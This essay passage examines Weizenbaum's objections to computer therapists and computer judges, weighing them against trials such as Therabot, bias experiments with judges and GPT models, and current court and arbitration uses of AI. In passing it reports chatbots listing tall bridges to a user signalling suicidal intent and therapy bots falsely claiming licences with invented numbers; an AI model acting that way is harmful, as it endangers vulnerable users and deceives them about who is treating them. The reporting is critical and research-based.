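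In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) answered two days later that lobotomy isn't a cure if it destroys essential parts of the personality. He did not defend any existing program and thought work on a computer therapist was premature until scientists understood the mind better. But he objected when Weizenbaum called such work "obscene", because once people regard research as an obscenity, some will try to stop it. He asked whether it was immoral even to try to write a program for psychiatric treatment if researchers took the usual medical precautions, such as testing whether it worked and what side effects it had.

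The two men were closer on lobotomy than their tone suggests. Neither thought it was a cure in any full sense, so Weizenbaum put the word "cure" in quotation marks and McCarthy refused to use it. If computer therapy relieved a woman's depression but left her thinking of herself as a faulty appliance, McCarthy would have to count that as a serious side-effect. Their actual disagreement was about whether anyone needed to test for this harm. Weizenbaum thought he could predict it from what a computer is, whereas McCarthy wanted evidence.

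The medical trial McCarthy proposed would measure harm to patients, but it would miss the harm to everyone else that also worried Weizenbaum.

In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, Benjamin Kuipers (1976), of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, took a position between them. He pointed out that a psychiatrist and a patient need to share a good deal of culture, and he expected an enormous cultural gulf between people and any intelligent computer. He therefore considered computers unsuitable as psychiatrists, but "as a technical judgment, rather than as a moral judgment". The gulf has turned out narrower than he expected. Language models learn from what people have written about grief, marriage and fear, though they have never experienced these. If Kuipers's reason was the right one, the objection to computer therapists gets weaker as the programs improve.

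A trial could test Weizenbaum's claim about patients by measuring how they see themselves rather than counting their symptoms. Researchers could randomly assign patients to a chatbot, a human therapist or a workbook. Before and after treatment, they could ask patients how far they saw themselves as people who make choices and how far as mechanisms in need of repair. If the patients who used the chatbot did no worse than the others on this measure, it would be hard to argue that computer therapy *necessarily* leads people to see themselves as objects.

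His claim about culture is much harder to test, because everybody in a trial lives in the same society. If computer therapy gradually changed society's idea of what a person is, the comparison group's idea would change too, and the trial would find no difference.

Much of the evidence in this argument bears on neither claim. A user's fondness for a chatbot doesn't show that it has cured or degraded her. A dangerous reply is a good reason to repair or withdraw the program, but the repaired program could still have the effects Weizenbaum feared.

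### Does it help patients?

Computer programs were helping some patients well before language models. In Psychiatric Times' *Physician Fills Niche Self-Administered Psychotherapy Programs*, the psychiatrist John Greist reported that users of a program for obsessive-compulsive disorder improved at least as much as people usually do with medication, though substantially less than they would with the best behaviour therapists. He added that fewer than 10% of people could get to those therapists. Colby had made the same argument, but Greist had results to support it.

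The first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot built on a generative language model appeared in March 2025. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth College had trained on therapy conversations written by experts. The 210 participants were adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them the chatbot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

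| Symptoms | Average change after four weeks: Therabot | Average change after four weeks: waiting list | Effect size at four and eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | −6.1 points | −2.6 points | 0.85–0.90 |
| Anxiety | −2.3 points | −0.1 points | 0.79–0.84 |
| Eating disorder risk | −9.8 points | −1.7 points | 0.63–0.82 |

(Each row uses a different questionnaire, so the points aren't comparable between rows. The effect size puts the difference between the two groups in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large.)

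People used Therabot for more than six hours on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist.

These are good results for a first trial, but a waiting list is easy to beat. Everyone knew which group they were in, so hope may have accounted for part of the improvement, and people told to wait for treatment may put off helping themselves. The trial does not show that Therabot works as well as a therapist. In their commentary *Against What Standard?*, Abu Ghanem and Greenbaum (2026) argue that regulators should often compare a chatbot instead with what the patient would otherwise get, which may be a place on a waiting list or nothing. They are right about a patient who has no other choice, but a health service deciding whether to hire therapists or buy software needs to know how the two compare.

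A smaller study, *The use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (Spytska, 2025), compared a chatbot called Friend with psychologists in treating 104 women with anxiety disorders in war zones in Ukraine. Anxiety fell by 30–35% among the women who used the chatbot and by 45–50% among those who saw a psychologist. But the second group had three sessions a week, which is far more human therapy than most patients anywhere can get.

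Staff also read Therabot's conversations and stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. That is 28 interventions for 106 people, or roughly one for every four. At the same rate, a service with a million users would need more than 260,000. The trial therefore supports the supervisory role Colby described for therapists more than his hope of escaping the staff shortage. Later models may need less correction, but a company that removes the supervision can't cite this trial as evidence that its product is safe.

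The trial answers McCarthy's question about whether the treatment works, at least over eight weeks. None of its main results concerns self-image, so they provide no evidence for or against Weizenbaum's fear.

### The machine doesn't understand

People who object to computer therapy often treat three claims as one: that the machine doesn't understand, that it deceives the patient, and that the practice degrades our idea of a person. Each can be true without the others. ELIZA obviously didn't understand its users, and this could have been dangerous. In the sample conversation, the user types "I need some help" and ELIZA responds with a question about what getting some help would mean to her. The same rule would have turned "I need to die" into "What would it mean to you if you got to die?"

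Language models are far more capable, but they have made similar mistakes. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore and colleagues (2025) sent several models and commercial therapy chatbots messages that a patient in crisis might send. In one message, the writer said he had just lost his job and asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres. Some chatbots expressed sympathy about the job and then named bridges. The language models replied appropriately about 80% of the time, and some of the commercial chatbots did worse. Human therapists replied appropriately to 93% of the same messages.

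The researchers also gave the models descriptions of people with various conditions and asked questions such as how willing they would be to work closely with each person. The answers showed more stigma towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression. Larger and newer models showed no less stigma.

McBain and colleagues (2025) asked three leading chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 30 questions about suicide, repeating each question 100 times per chatbot. Clinicians had first rated how risky each question would be to answer. The chatbots' responses mostly matched the clinicians' ratings for the safest and riskiest questions but were inconsistent for those in between. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so the exact failure rates are out of date, but the failures are still a reason to test each new model on such messages before anyone offers it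 to patients.

Does it matter whether a chatbot understands if it gives good replies? The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem thought that Weizenbaum had confused whether technology can copy human abilities with whether it should. Ranisch and Meier illustrate the point with a car, which gets people where they want to go without having legs. Colby similarly wrote that a program only had to "deliver the requisite simulated conversational goods".

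The comparison with cars works for some parts of therapy. A person with a spider phobia needs exercises in the right order, and a good workbook can provide them without understanding anything. The comparison works less well for a widow who wants somebody to know what her husband was like. She may feel better after typing it all out, but nobody will know him any better unless a person reads it.

### The patient is deceived

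Weizenbaum's case was not only about deception, which a notice on the screen would solve, though some readers took it that way. In *My first published criticism of the computer industry*, Bryant recalls writing a news item in 1978 that gave the deceptiveness of "automated psychiatry" as the primary point of Weizenbaum's book.

Accounts of ELIZA's users differ on how many of them were deceived. An MIT professor quoted in Invention & Technology recalled with amazement how little people understood that they were talking to a computer, but the secretary certainly knew. Litwack (2024), a philosopher and practising psychotherapist, expects that users of today's chatbots will generally know they are talking to a program. A writer for the Prindle Institute used two therapy apps, Woebot and Wysa, for a month and found that neither hid that it was a program, and Woebot often mentioned its electronic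 friends.

Other chatbots have given users false credentials. In 2025 the American Psychological Association complained to federal regulators about characters on the Character.AI platform that presented themselves as psychologists, and journalists found chatbots on Instagram that claimed to be licensed therapists and made up licence numbers. A patient who believes such claims has agreed to treatment by a qualified professional and isn't getting it, even if the advice is good.

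A subtler difficulty is that people can know what a chatbot is and still respond to it as if it cared. In September 2023 OpenAI's head of safety described having a "quite emotional, personal conversation" about stress with ChatGPT's voice mode, according to The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I*. Few people could have known more about what she was talking to. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar et al., 2025) calls phrases such as "I understand" and "I see you" deceptive empathy when a chatbot uses them. The term seems a little strong if the user knows that the phrases are conventions, as readers know that a novel's narrator doesn't exist. But unlike those readers, the user may be asking for advice on a decision such as whether to leave her husband.

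Disclosure may also reduce the benefit. In late 2022 the peer-support service Koko let volunteers use a language model to help write messages to about 4,000 people. Its founder, Rob Morris, said that recipients rated these messages more highly than messages written by people alone, but that the messages stopped working once recipients learned a machine had helped. Morris reported this on social media, not in a controlled study. If he was right, some of the comfort depended on the false belief that people had written the messages alone. Therabot's participants improved even though they knew they were using a chatbot, so not every benefit requires such a belief.

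### The practice degrades our idea of a person

Weizenbaum's own objection holds even if a program understands perfectly and deceives nobody. In *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with Pörksen from some time after 1998, he said that people who took comfort from what computers still couldn't do were making a fatal mistake, because they were letting the machine become the measure of human dignity. He didn't mind scientists comparing the brain with a machine, since all understanding relies on comparisons, but he objected to the claim that a person is *nothing but* an information-processing system.

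That claim is less connected to computer therapy than Weizenbaum supposed. A patient can do exercises with a chatbot without forming any view of what people ultimately are. Pörksen objected that people feel and act as individuals and aren't helpless before an image of man. Weizenbaum replied by citing the crowds who cheered for Hitler, and recalled that the Nazis had portrayed Jews as vermin before murdering them. History shows that degrading images can make cruelty easier. But the Nazis meant to degrade people and had the power of a state. It would take much more evidence to show that an app which helps people sleep has a similar tendency.

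Some experimental evidence suggests that machines can affect how people see one another. In *AI-induced dehumanization* (2024), Kim and McGill showed people robots or virtual assistants that seemed to have social and emotional abilities. Participants then saw real people as somewhat less human and were more willing to accept poor treatment of them. This fits Weizenbaum's prediction, and since the effect came from machines that seemed to have feelings, it suggests that his concern becomes more serious as chatbots become more convincing. But the experiments measured immediate reactions, mostly from consumers thinking about products and workers, and didn't involve patients or therapy. Nobody knows whether the effect would last through a course of treatment, or whether the relief of getting better would outweigh it.

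Colby's point about the hospitals also applies here. The surgeons in Weizenbaum's example came to see their patients as objects, though no computers were involved. A patient who gets ten minutes every three months with a doctor who looks only at the prescription may feel more like an object than one who spends an hour with Therabot. A human doctor's presence doesn't guarantee that the patient is treated as a person, and Buchanan thought that a "whole person" was a less simple idea than Weizenbaum made it sound. To make his case, Weizenbaum would need to show that computers add to the harm that overworked institutions already do.

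### What lawmakers have restricted

American states have begun to restrict therapy by AI, for different reasons. Utah's law of March 2025 mainly addresses deception. It requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limits what companies can do with users' information. A Nevada law passed that June prohibits presenting an AI system as able to provide mental health care.

Illinois went further in August 2025 with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy there, and they may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if a professional reviews and approves it. It may also handle administrative work such as scheduling, and may help with session records if the client consents. Each violation can bring a fine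 of up to $10,000. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy.

The Illinois law has nearly the effect Weizenbaum wanted, because a company can't satisfy it by telling patients the truth or by proving that its chatbot works. But its stated purpose is to ensure that patients get care from qualified, licensed people. That is an argument about competence and who answers for mistakes, and a legislator who relied on it alone would have to reconsider if chatbots passed enough trials.

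Oddly, the law also seems stricter on supervised chatbots than on unsupervised ones. It appears to forbid a clinic from offering a program like Therabot, even if staff read every conversation, because the program would be talking to clients therapeutically. It mostly doesn't cover general chatbots that don't claim to provide therapy, although a very large number of people confide in them. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations showing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million users a week, that is over a million people.

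A California law that took effect in January 2026 addresses part of this gap. It covers companion chatbots, which people use for company or friendship, whether or not anyone calls it therapy. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including directing them to crisis services. They must also tell users that they are talking to AI when a reasonable person might think otherwise.

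## The computer as judge

A defendant can't walk away from a computer judge the way a patient can stop using a computer therapist. Yet a judge's work looks easier to program than a therapist's, because courts publish their rules and explain their decisions in writing. The argument over whether a computer could judge grew out of a question that, according to Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, McCarthy put to him in a debate: "What do judges know that we cannot tell a computer?" Weizenbaum wrote that McCarthy's own answer was "nothing".

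That account comes from an opponent, and McCarthy was more cautious when he wrote about the subject himself. In *Reply to Weizenbaum* (McCarthy, 1986), he set no limit on how much understanding of people a program might eventually contain. He thought a program might even learn by experiment how people work and come to know more about them than they know about themselves, as people know more about dogs than dogs do. But he called this "just an opinion" and did not think the problem was "ripe for attack".

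The question also assumes that people can put a judge's knowledge into words. A judge who has listened to witnesses for thirty years may sense that one is bluffing without being able to say how she knows. Like the cloth buyer's skill, this is tacit knowledge, which a program might pick up from examples. So a computer might be able to judge even if there could be a great deal that a judge knows and can't tell it.

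### Weizenbaum's argument from alien grounds

Weizenbaum called even asking the question "a monstrous obscenity", in a passage that Moor quotes. He had already argued that a computer must always be alien to some human affairs because it doesn't grow up as a person does. He now added that judging people is one of those affairs, so a computer would judge on grounds no human being should accept, even when its decision was correct.

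In *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, D'Amato (1977), a law professor at Northwestern University, disagreed with Weizenbaum but fairly summarised his examples of what sets computers apart. In D'Amato's summary, a computer has no hands, so it can't know what two young people in love feel when they hold hands; it can't hope, and it has no fear of death, so it couldn't empathise with a defendant on trial for his life.

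Weizenbaum's argument is weakest at its last step, where he moves from calling a computer's grounds for a decision "alien" to calling them "unacceptable." "Alien" only describes where the grounds come from, so he needed a further reason to reject them. He couldn't say that alien grounds produce wrong decisions, since he had allowed that they might produce correct ones.

He might have meant that a correct decision on a bad ground is only luck. Suppose a program convicts people of shoplifting because of the brand of shoes they wear, and is right 95 times in 100. Nobody should accept that, because shoes don't make anyone guilty. But the same objection, that the ground is irrelevant, applies to a judge who convicts people because of their accent, and his prejudice isn't alien.

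A better reason is that courts owe people an explanation they can understand and dispute. A woman who loses custody of her children should be able to see why and to tell an appeal court where the reasoning went wrong. She couldn't do this if nobody could understand the computer's grounds. But even a computer whose intelligence is alien to ours could argue from the statute in terms any lawyer could follow, so the objection applies only to computers that can't explain their decisions.

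Weizenbaum could also have argued that a judge should be someone who lives under the law she applies and could herself go to prison or lose a child. This objection would hold however much computers improved. But it is about who judges, and it would apply even if the computer decided cases on the same grounds as a good judge.

He ended the passage with a more modest claim, which *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes in full. Since nobody now has any way of making computers wise, Weizenbaum wrote, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The repeated "now" limits this claim to the present, but a few lines earlier he had said that the grounds would be unacceptable "always and necessarily". If the objection is that computers aren't yet wise, then evidence of a wise computer would remove it, and the dispute is about competence.

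Kuipers had called the cultural gulf between people and computers a technical reason not to use computers as psychiatrists, and he said the same about using them as judges. He added that until people know what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility for its actions, a person must answer for whatever it does.

### Moor's informed outsider

Weizenbaum had compared computers to people from another culture, whose grounds for a decision would be inappropriate to the context. Moor replied that Weizenbaum had confused lack of information with lack of competence. A visiting physician may make better medical decisions than anyone in the community she visits, and a computer may be very good at deciding how to treat a bacterial infection even though it never catches one. An informed outsider can have the ability to decide, though there may be good reasons to refuse outsiders the power to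 do so.

Moor's medical example makes his case easier to argue than a legal one would. A bacterium behaves in much the same way everywhere, so a physician needs to know little about local customs to identify it. But a judge deciding whether a driver behaved "reasonably" applies a standard that consists partly of what people in that place expect of one another.

Still, outsiders already judge cases from several Caribbean countries, whose final court of appeal is the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London. Its judges, few of whom have lived in those countries, learn the local law from documents and lawyers' arguments, as a computer would have to. Campaigners for leaving the Privy Council have complained mainly about sovereignty, and much less about the quality of its legal reasoning. This fits Moor's distinction between the ability to decide and the power to decide. The example shows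 that distance from a society is a matter of degree and that people can overcome much of it by study. It doesn't fully answer Weizenbaum, because his outsider has no human body or childhood.

Moor also found that Weizenbaum was unclear about what he meant by the "bases" of a decision. They could be the computer's inner workings or the reasons it gives. If they are the inner workings, asking whether a computer decides as people do is usually fruitless, because the answer depends on how those workings are described. Samuel's checkers program looked ahead as human players do but scored positions differently. If a computer ever judges better than people, its inner workings will very likely differ from theirs.

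Taking "bases" to mean reasons, Moor could imagine a computer that supported its judgments with detailed precedents or even a superb theory of justice. He accepted that this might never happen. But Weizenbaum had claimed that a computer's bases are necessarily unacceptable, and Moor thought Weizenbaum had not shown this for either meaning of the word.

### How to tell whether a judge is competent

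Moor thought that the way to test competence depends on how clear the standard is for a right decision. A bet on a horse race has a clear standard, because the horse either wins or loses. After enough bets, people can judge the bettor by his record, and it hardly matters if he can't explain his choices. A professor's grades have a fuzzy standard. Nobody can count how many were "correct", so a colleague checking them has to look at the professor's reasons for each one. Moor thought that inspecting a computer's program could also help, especially if the program couldn't give reasons, but that a good enough performance would be sufficient evidence by itself.

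His example of a program that can be tested under a fuzzy standard was MYCIN, which advised doctors on antibiotics for hospital patients with bacterial infections. Doctors often have to start treatment before the laboratory has identified the organism, and not every doctor is a specialist. MYCIN had more than 200 rules, each with a set of conditions and a conclusion. One rule was that if an organism is rod-shaped, doesn't take the Gram stain and grows without oxygen, there is fairly good evidence that it is a bacteroides. The program asked the doctor for test results, then for details such as allergies and kidney function, and recommended a treatment. The doctor could ask at any point why it needed a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and it would show the rules it was using.

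In a preliminary evaluation, experts found MYCIN's recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. Moor took this as evidence that competence can be evaluated even when the standards are fuzzy, but the figure means little without a comparison, because experts also reject one another's advice. A blinded trial published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979 made such a comparison. Outside specialists rated treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. They accepted 65% of MYCIN's recommendations, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% of those from each of five members of Stanford's medical faculty.

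Some of a judge's decisions have a fairly clear standard. In New York, a judge setting bail is supposed to consider whether the defendant will come back for trial, and if he is released, everyone can later see whether he did. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program on several hundred thousand arrests in New York City. They estimated that if judges had followed its predictions, up to 24.7% fewer defendants would have failed to appear, with no more people in jail. The estimate is uncertain because nobody knows what the defendants whom judges jailed would have done if released. But the evidence strongly suggests that a computer can do this one task better than judges.

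Most judging has a less clear standard. No later event can show that a sentence should have been four years instead of six, so Moor's test has to rely on the reasons given. The comparison with MYCIN starts to fail here. MYCIN's explanations were trustworthy because it displayed the rules it had used, but another program could reach its decision in one way and compose its reasons in another. Good reasons would then show only that the program could produce them, just as a barrister can argue well for either side.

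### What the lawyers proposed

Lawyers had begun to discuss such programs before Weizenbaum's book appeared. In "Some Speculation about Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning" (1970), Buchanan, who worked on DENDRAL and MYCIN and later reviewed Weizenbaum's book, and the lawyer Thomas Headrick asked whether a computer could reason as lawyers do. They mainly wanted to help advocates. A lawyer starts with what the client wants, looks for rules that would produce it, and searches for analogies between the client's facts and those of earlier cases. Buchanan and Headrick thought a program might help with each of these tasks, and that trying to write one would teach lawyers something about their own thinking.

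By 1977 the law professor Thorne McCarty (no relation to John McCarthy) had written one such program, TAXMAN. It used definitions he had taken from the American tax code to deduce whether a corporate reorganisation qualified for special tax treatment.

D'Amato asked what would follow if a computer replaced the judge, though he wasn't proposing to install one soon. He used the idea to explore whether we can have the rule of law instead of the rule of persons. For the sake of argument, he assumed that legal theorists had made the law completely determinable, so that even the hardest case had an answer in existing statutes and precedents. A computer would give the same answer every time anyone entered the same facts.

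The computer would find the answer by multiple regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of many facts contributes to a result. D'Amato's example was choice of law. When a resident of one state is injured in another, a court has to decide which state's law applies. Under the leading American summary of the rules, judges should consider factors such as where the injury happened and where the parties live, and weigh them "according to their relative importance", which gives judges discretion over the weights.

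A research team would enter the facts of every reported case along with its outcome, scored +1 if the court used its own state's law and −1 if it used the other state's. Suppose the regression produced this formula, in which each fact counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't:

score = 0.5 × (both parties live in the home state) − 0.7 × (injury happened in the other state) + 0.6 × (injury happened on a plane passing over)

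For two residents of the home state in a car crash, the score is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, so the other state's law applies. If the same injury happens on a plane, the score is 0.4, so the home state's law applies. The computer learns from the cases that the state underneath a plane matters less than the state whose road a car is on. A real formula would contain dozens of facts, and a score near zero would mean that the law was almost evenly balanced.

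D'Amato favored computer judges mainly because their rulings would be predictable. Lawyers on both sides could type in the facts they hoped to prove, and the same facts would always give the same number. If one side would win on either version of the facts, the other would have no reason to go on. If the result depended on which version was true, both would know exactly which facts to dispute, and a jury could decide them. He expected fewer lawsuits, lower fees and better access to justice for the poor.

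He wanted to begin with choice of law, procedure and jurisdiction because mistakes there would do the least harm. Such disputes take up a lot of time, since the side with the weaker case can always gain from dragging them out, and he believed most people would prefer a cheap and prompt answer to a right one. He thought getting the right answer mattered more when a defendant was on trial for his life. He also considered criminal cases the worst place to start because an American jury can acquit somebody who has plainly broken the law, and a computer that must follow the law could not.

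Berry quotes a passage in which Weizenbaum refused to call a computer's decision a judgment, since it would be a logical process "which could have only one outcome". D'Amato considered such a process very nearly a definition of the rule of law. He asked whether "human judgment" might be a polite name for arbitrariness or bias, such as a judge's unconscious preference for litigants who show him respect.

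### Bias and frozen law

D'Amato was too optimistic about bias, because his computer learns its weights from judges' past decisions. He wrote that computers would have no bias unless someone programmed it in, and that a computer would ignore the race and wealth of the people before it. But if judges used to rule against poor tenants, the regression will count being poor against a tenant. Leaving out income doesn't solve this, because another fact, such as paying rent by the week, may be correlated with being poor and take on the weight that income would have had.

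D'Amato worried that the computer might find that people with a certain number of letters in their names tended to win, so he wanted the research team to leave out every fact that courts hadn't relied on in their reasoning. That would exclude the length of names, but it assumes that judges' opinions disclose what really moved them, and D'Amato began his article by remarking how good judges are at rationalising their results.

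The law would also stop developing, as he admitted, because every new decision would only reflect the old ones. In *Wilcox v. Wilcox* (1965), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide whether a Wisconsin passenger could sue a Wisconsin driver over an accident in Nebraska, whose law would probably have blocked her claim. Under a long line of precedents, the law of the place of the accident applied. The court overruled them on grounds of public policy and applied Wisconsin's law. A computer that had learned from those precedents would have applied Nebraska's.

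D'Amato proposed several safeguards. The legislature could change the law at any time, which would be fairer than judges changing it after the event at one party's expense. A higher court could review every case that scored between −0.05 and 0.05. The computer could also produce a second number measuring how well the result fitted the public policies that judges had announced, and a human court would make the final decision on that fit.

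Reviewing close cases wouldn't have helped in *Wilcox*, because the long line of precedents on one side would have put the score far from zero, and no court would have looked at the case. The second number wouldn't have helped much either if no earlier judge had stated the policy. Reviewing close scores catches cases in which the old law is unclear, but the rules that courts overturn are usually clear and seem wrong. D'Amato answered that the *Wilcox* court may itself have been wrong, since the insurer had perhaps set its premiums based on the old rule. That is possible, but a system that can change only through legislation needs a legislature that attends to problems like this.

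He found it harder to predict whether people would accept such a court as legitimate. He thought ordinary people might trust a computer more than judges, who can't fully escape their prejudices or their privileged position in society. He expected little sense of dehumanisation because the drama of a trial lies mostly in establishing the facts, which people would still do. This seems right for a dispute over jurisdiction but is less convincing for sentencing, where the facts may be settled and the court has to decide what to do about them. He conceded that on such questions Weizenbaum could be right about bizarre results, and that people would probably always insist on a human supreme court.

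### What moved the judges in *Judge AI*

In 2025 Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago published *Judge AI*, which compared a language model with real judges on the same case. They repeated an experiment from 2016 in which the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had given 31 American federal judges up to 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. The judges received briefs, a statement of facts, the trial judgment and an earlier decision of the tribunal. Spamann and Klöhn varied two things at random:

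- **Precedent.** For some judges, the earlier decision supported the conviction. For others, it supported the defendant.
- **Sympathy.** Some judges read about a likeable defendant and others about an unpleasant one. The difference had no bearing on whether he was guilty in law.

This design is a useful addition to Moor's tests because it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. If judges convict the unpleasant man more often than the likeable one on the same evidence, the defendant's character must have affected their verdicts, even if they deny it.

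Posner and Saran put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. It followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while the federal judges had done the reverse. Law students in the experiment had behaved much like the model. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked. They concluded that it was a formalist, a judge who applies the rules and ignores everything else.

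In *Judges in the Lab* (2021), Spamann and colleagues gave a version of the war crimes case to 299 judges from seven countries. In another experiment, Daniel Klerman and Spamann asked 61 federal judges which state's law governed a car accident, the kind of question D'Amato wanted to computerise first. Posner and Saran later gave that case to a newer model, GPT-5, in a second paper, *Silicon Formalism*.

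| Who decided | Case | Effect of the law | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 US federal judges | War crimes | None detectable | Large |
| Law students | War crimes | Strong | Little or none |
| GPT-4o | War crimes | Strong | Little or none |
| 299 judges, seven countries | War crimes | Barely detectable | Probably larger than that of precedent |
| 61 US federal judges | Car accident | Weak at best; 52% of decisions followed the law | None detectable |
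| GPT-5 | Car accident | 100% of decisions followed the law | None detectable |

The judges are probably better than this table suggests. The first experiment had only about eight judges in each of its four groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent. The precedent was also fairly weak, and a judge could reasonably decline to follow it. The larger study makes chance a less likely explanation. In the car accident case, some judges had to apply a flexible standard of the kind D'Amato quoted, and a judge who weighs the factors differently from the researchers hasn't necessarily made a mistake. All the judges also worked alone and quickly, without their usual clerks and colleagues. Even so, 52% is a poor score on a question with two possible answers.

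Asking GPT-4o the same question many times is like asking one judge many times, so the results are weak evidence of how other models would decide. The cases also came with settled facts and tidy briefs, so deciding them didn't require judging whether a witness was lying.

These results support Weizenbaum against Moor in one respect, because the model decided on different grounds from experienced judges, as Weizenbaum had predicted. But its grounds were not alien to people, since law students decided in the same way, and courts tell the public that they follow precedent. The judges' own grounds are hard to defend. In the war crimes case, their written reasons discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's character. If a decision is unacceptable when a litigant can't see or challenge its real basis, that objection applies to these judges as much as to any computer.

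That favours Moor on the main point, because Weizenbaum said that a computer's grounds would always and necessarily be unacceptable, and here they weren't. But the same finding weakens Moor's test. He proposed checking decisions made under fuzzy standards by looking at the reasons for them, and the judges' reasons didn't show what had influenced them. Researchers discovered it only by changing a fact that shouldn't have mattered and seeing whether the decisions changed. A court considering a computer could test it this way much more easily than it could test a judge, since it could run the same case a thousand times with a different name, accent or income.

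A more sympathetic reading of the judges' behaviour is that students apply the rules they have just learned, while experience may have taught judges when a rule gives a bad result. Weizenbaum might have called that wisdom, and a formalist computer would lack it. The experiment can't rule out such wisdom in general, but it is a poor example of it, because a defendant's manner has little to do with whether he helped to commit a war crime. His manner might properly affect his sentence, but a judge who thinks it should also affect the verdict ought to say so in the judgment.

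A good average score also wouldn't show that one computer should replace many judges. Suppose a thousand cases depend on the same unclear point of law, and each judge, deciding independently, has an 80% chance of getting it right. About 200 cases will be decided wrongly, but the conflicting decisions will alert an appeal court to the problem. If a single program with the same 80% chance decides all the cases identically, the average number of mistakes is the same, but there is a one-in-five chance that it gets all thousand wrong, and no conflicting decisions would reveal the error. D'Amato counted perfect consistency among a computer's advantages, and it does help litigants plan their affairs, but it also removes one of the ordinary ways courts discover their mistakes.

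### Where courts and arbitrators use AI

Arbitration has gone further than the courts, because the parties choose who will decide their dispute and can agree to let a program take part. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that are argued entirely in writing. Its developers trained it on more than 1,500 awards from earlier construction cases. It summarises each side's claims, assesses the evidence and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it. This is close to the combination of computer and judge that D'Amato thought people would accept most easily. He had also advised starting with cases where little was at stake, and a dispute over an unpaid roofing invoice has lower stakes than a criminal trial.

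It matters a good deal whether people have consented to be judged by a computer. In April 2025 a man who had lost an arbitration against the games company Valve asked a federal court in California to overturn the award, alleging that the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to write it. He complained that he had agreed to a human decision and hadn't received one. If so, he would have a grievance even if the award was correct.

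Reports of computers replacing judges outright have mostly been exaggerated. In 2019 *Wired* reported that Estonia was designing a "robot judge" for claims under €7,000, but in 2022 the Estonian justice ministry said it was not. Chinese courts use AI extensively to search for similar cases and draft documents, and a court in Shenzhen introduced a language model to assist its judges in 2024. But the Supreme People's Court had told judges in December 2022 that AI must not decide cases in their place and that they remain responsible for the outcome. Some countries forbid automated judgments by statute.

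Judges have also begun using chatbots on their own initiative. In January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in the Colombian city of Cartagena, asked ChatGPT whether an autistic boy's family should have to pay fees for his therapy, and included its answers in his ruling. Colombia's Constitutional Court held the following year that judges may use such tools for support but can't hand over their reasoning to them. In the United States, two federal judges issued orders under their own names that contained serious errors, including invented quotations, and withdrew them in 2025. In October they told the Senate that a law clerk in one case and an intern in the other had used AI to help draft the orders.

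American courts have used simpler programs for much longer, to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a man whom a Wisconsin court had sentenced to six years in prison objected that the judge had seen a risk score from a program called COMPAS, whose owner kept its formula secret. Loomis could check the answers about his past that went into the program, but he couldn't find out how much each one counted. The state supreme court upheld the sentence, saying that judges could consider such a score as long as it wasn't the determining factor and they received a written warning about its limits. Weizenbaum never had to face this arrangement, in which the computer doesn't make the decision but influences it by an amount nobody can measure.

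In Moor's terms, a person has the power to decide in almost all these cases, and the program supplies part of the ability. Whether the person still exercises judgement depends on what they do with the draft. If arbitrators changed none of the first 500 draft awards, the program might be excellent, or the arbitrators might have stopped reading closely. The arbitration association could find out by occasionally sending them drafts with a deliberate mistake, such as a misread contract clause, and counting how many they caught before anyone issued the award.

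## Computers in the command of war

A bombing cannot be undone, unlike a bad arbitration award, which a court can set aside. Weizenbaum believed that the American military had nonetheless gone further than any court in letting computers decide, and that its leaders no longer felt responsible for the results. In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that computers had effectively chosen which hamlets to bomb in the Vietnam War, and that the officers operating them had no idea how they worked.

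He blamed this on the way large programs grow. One team writes a program, other people add to it and patch it for years, and the original programmers leave. Eventually nobody can explain why it produces a particular result, so an official who acts on that result can't explain his own decision. Wiener had warned against shifting responsibility onto the machine, but Weizenbaum thought that where nobody understood the programs, responsibility had disappeared.

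### Vietnam and Cambodia

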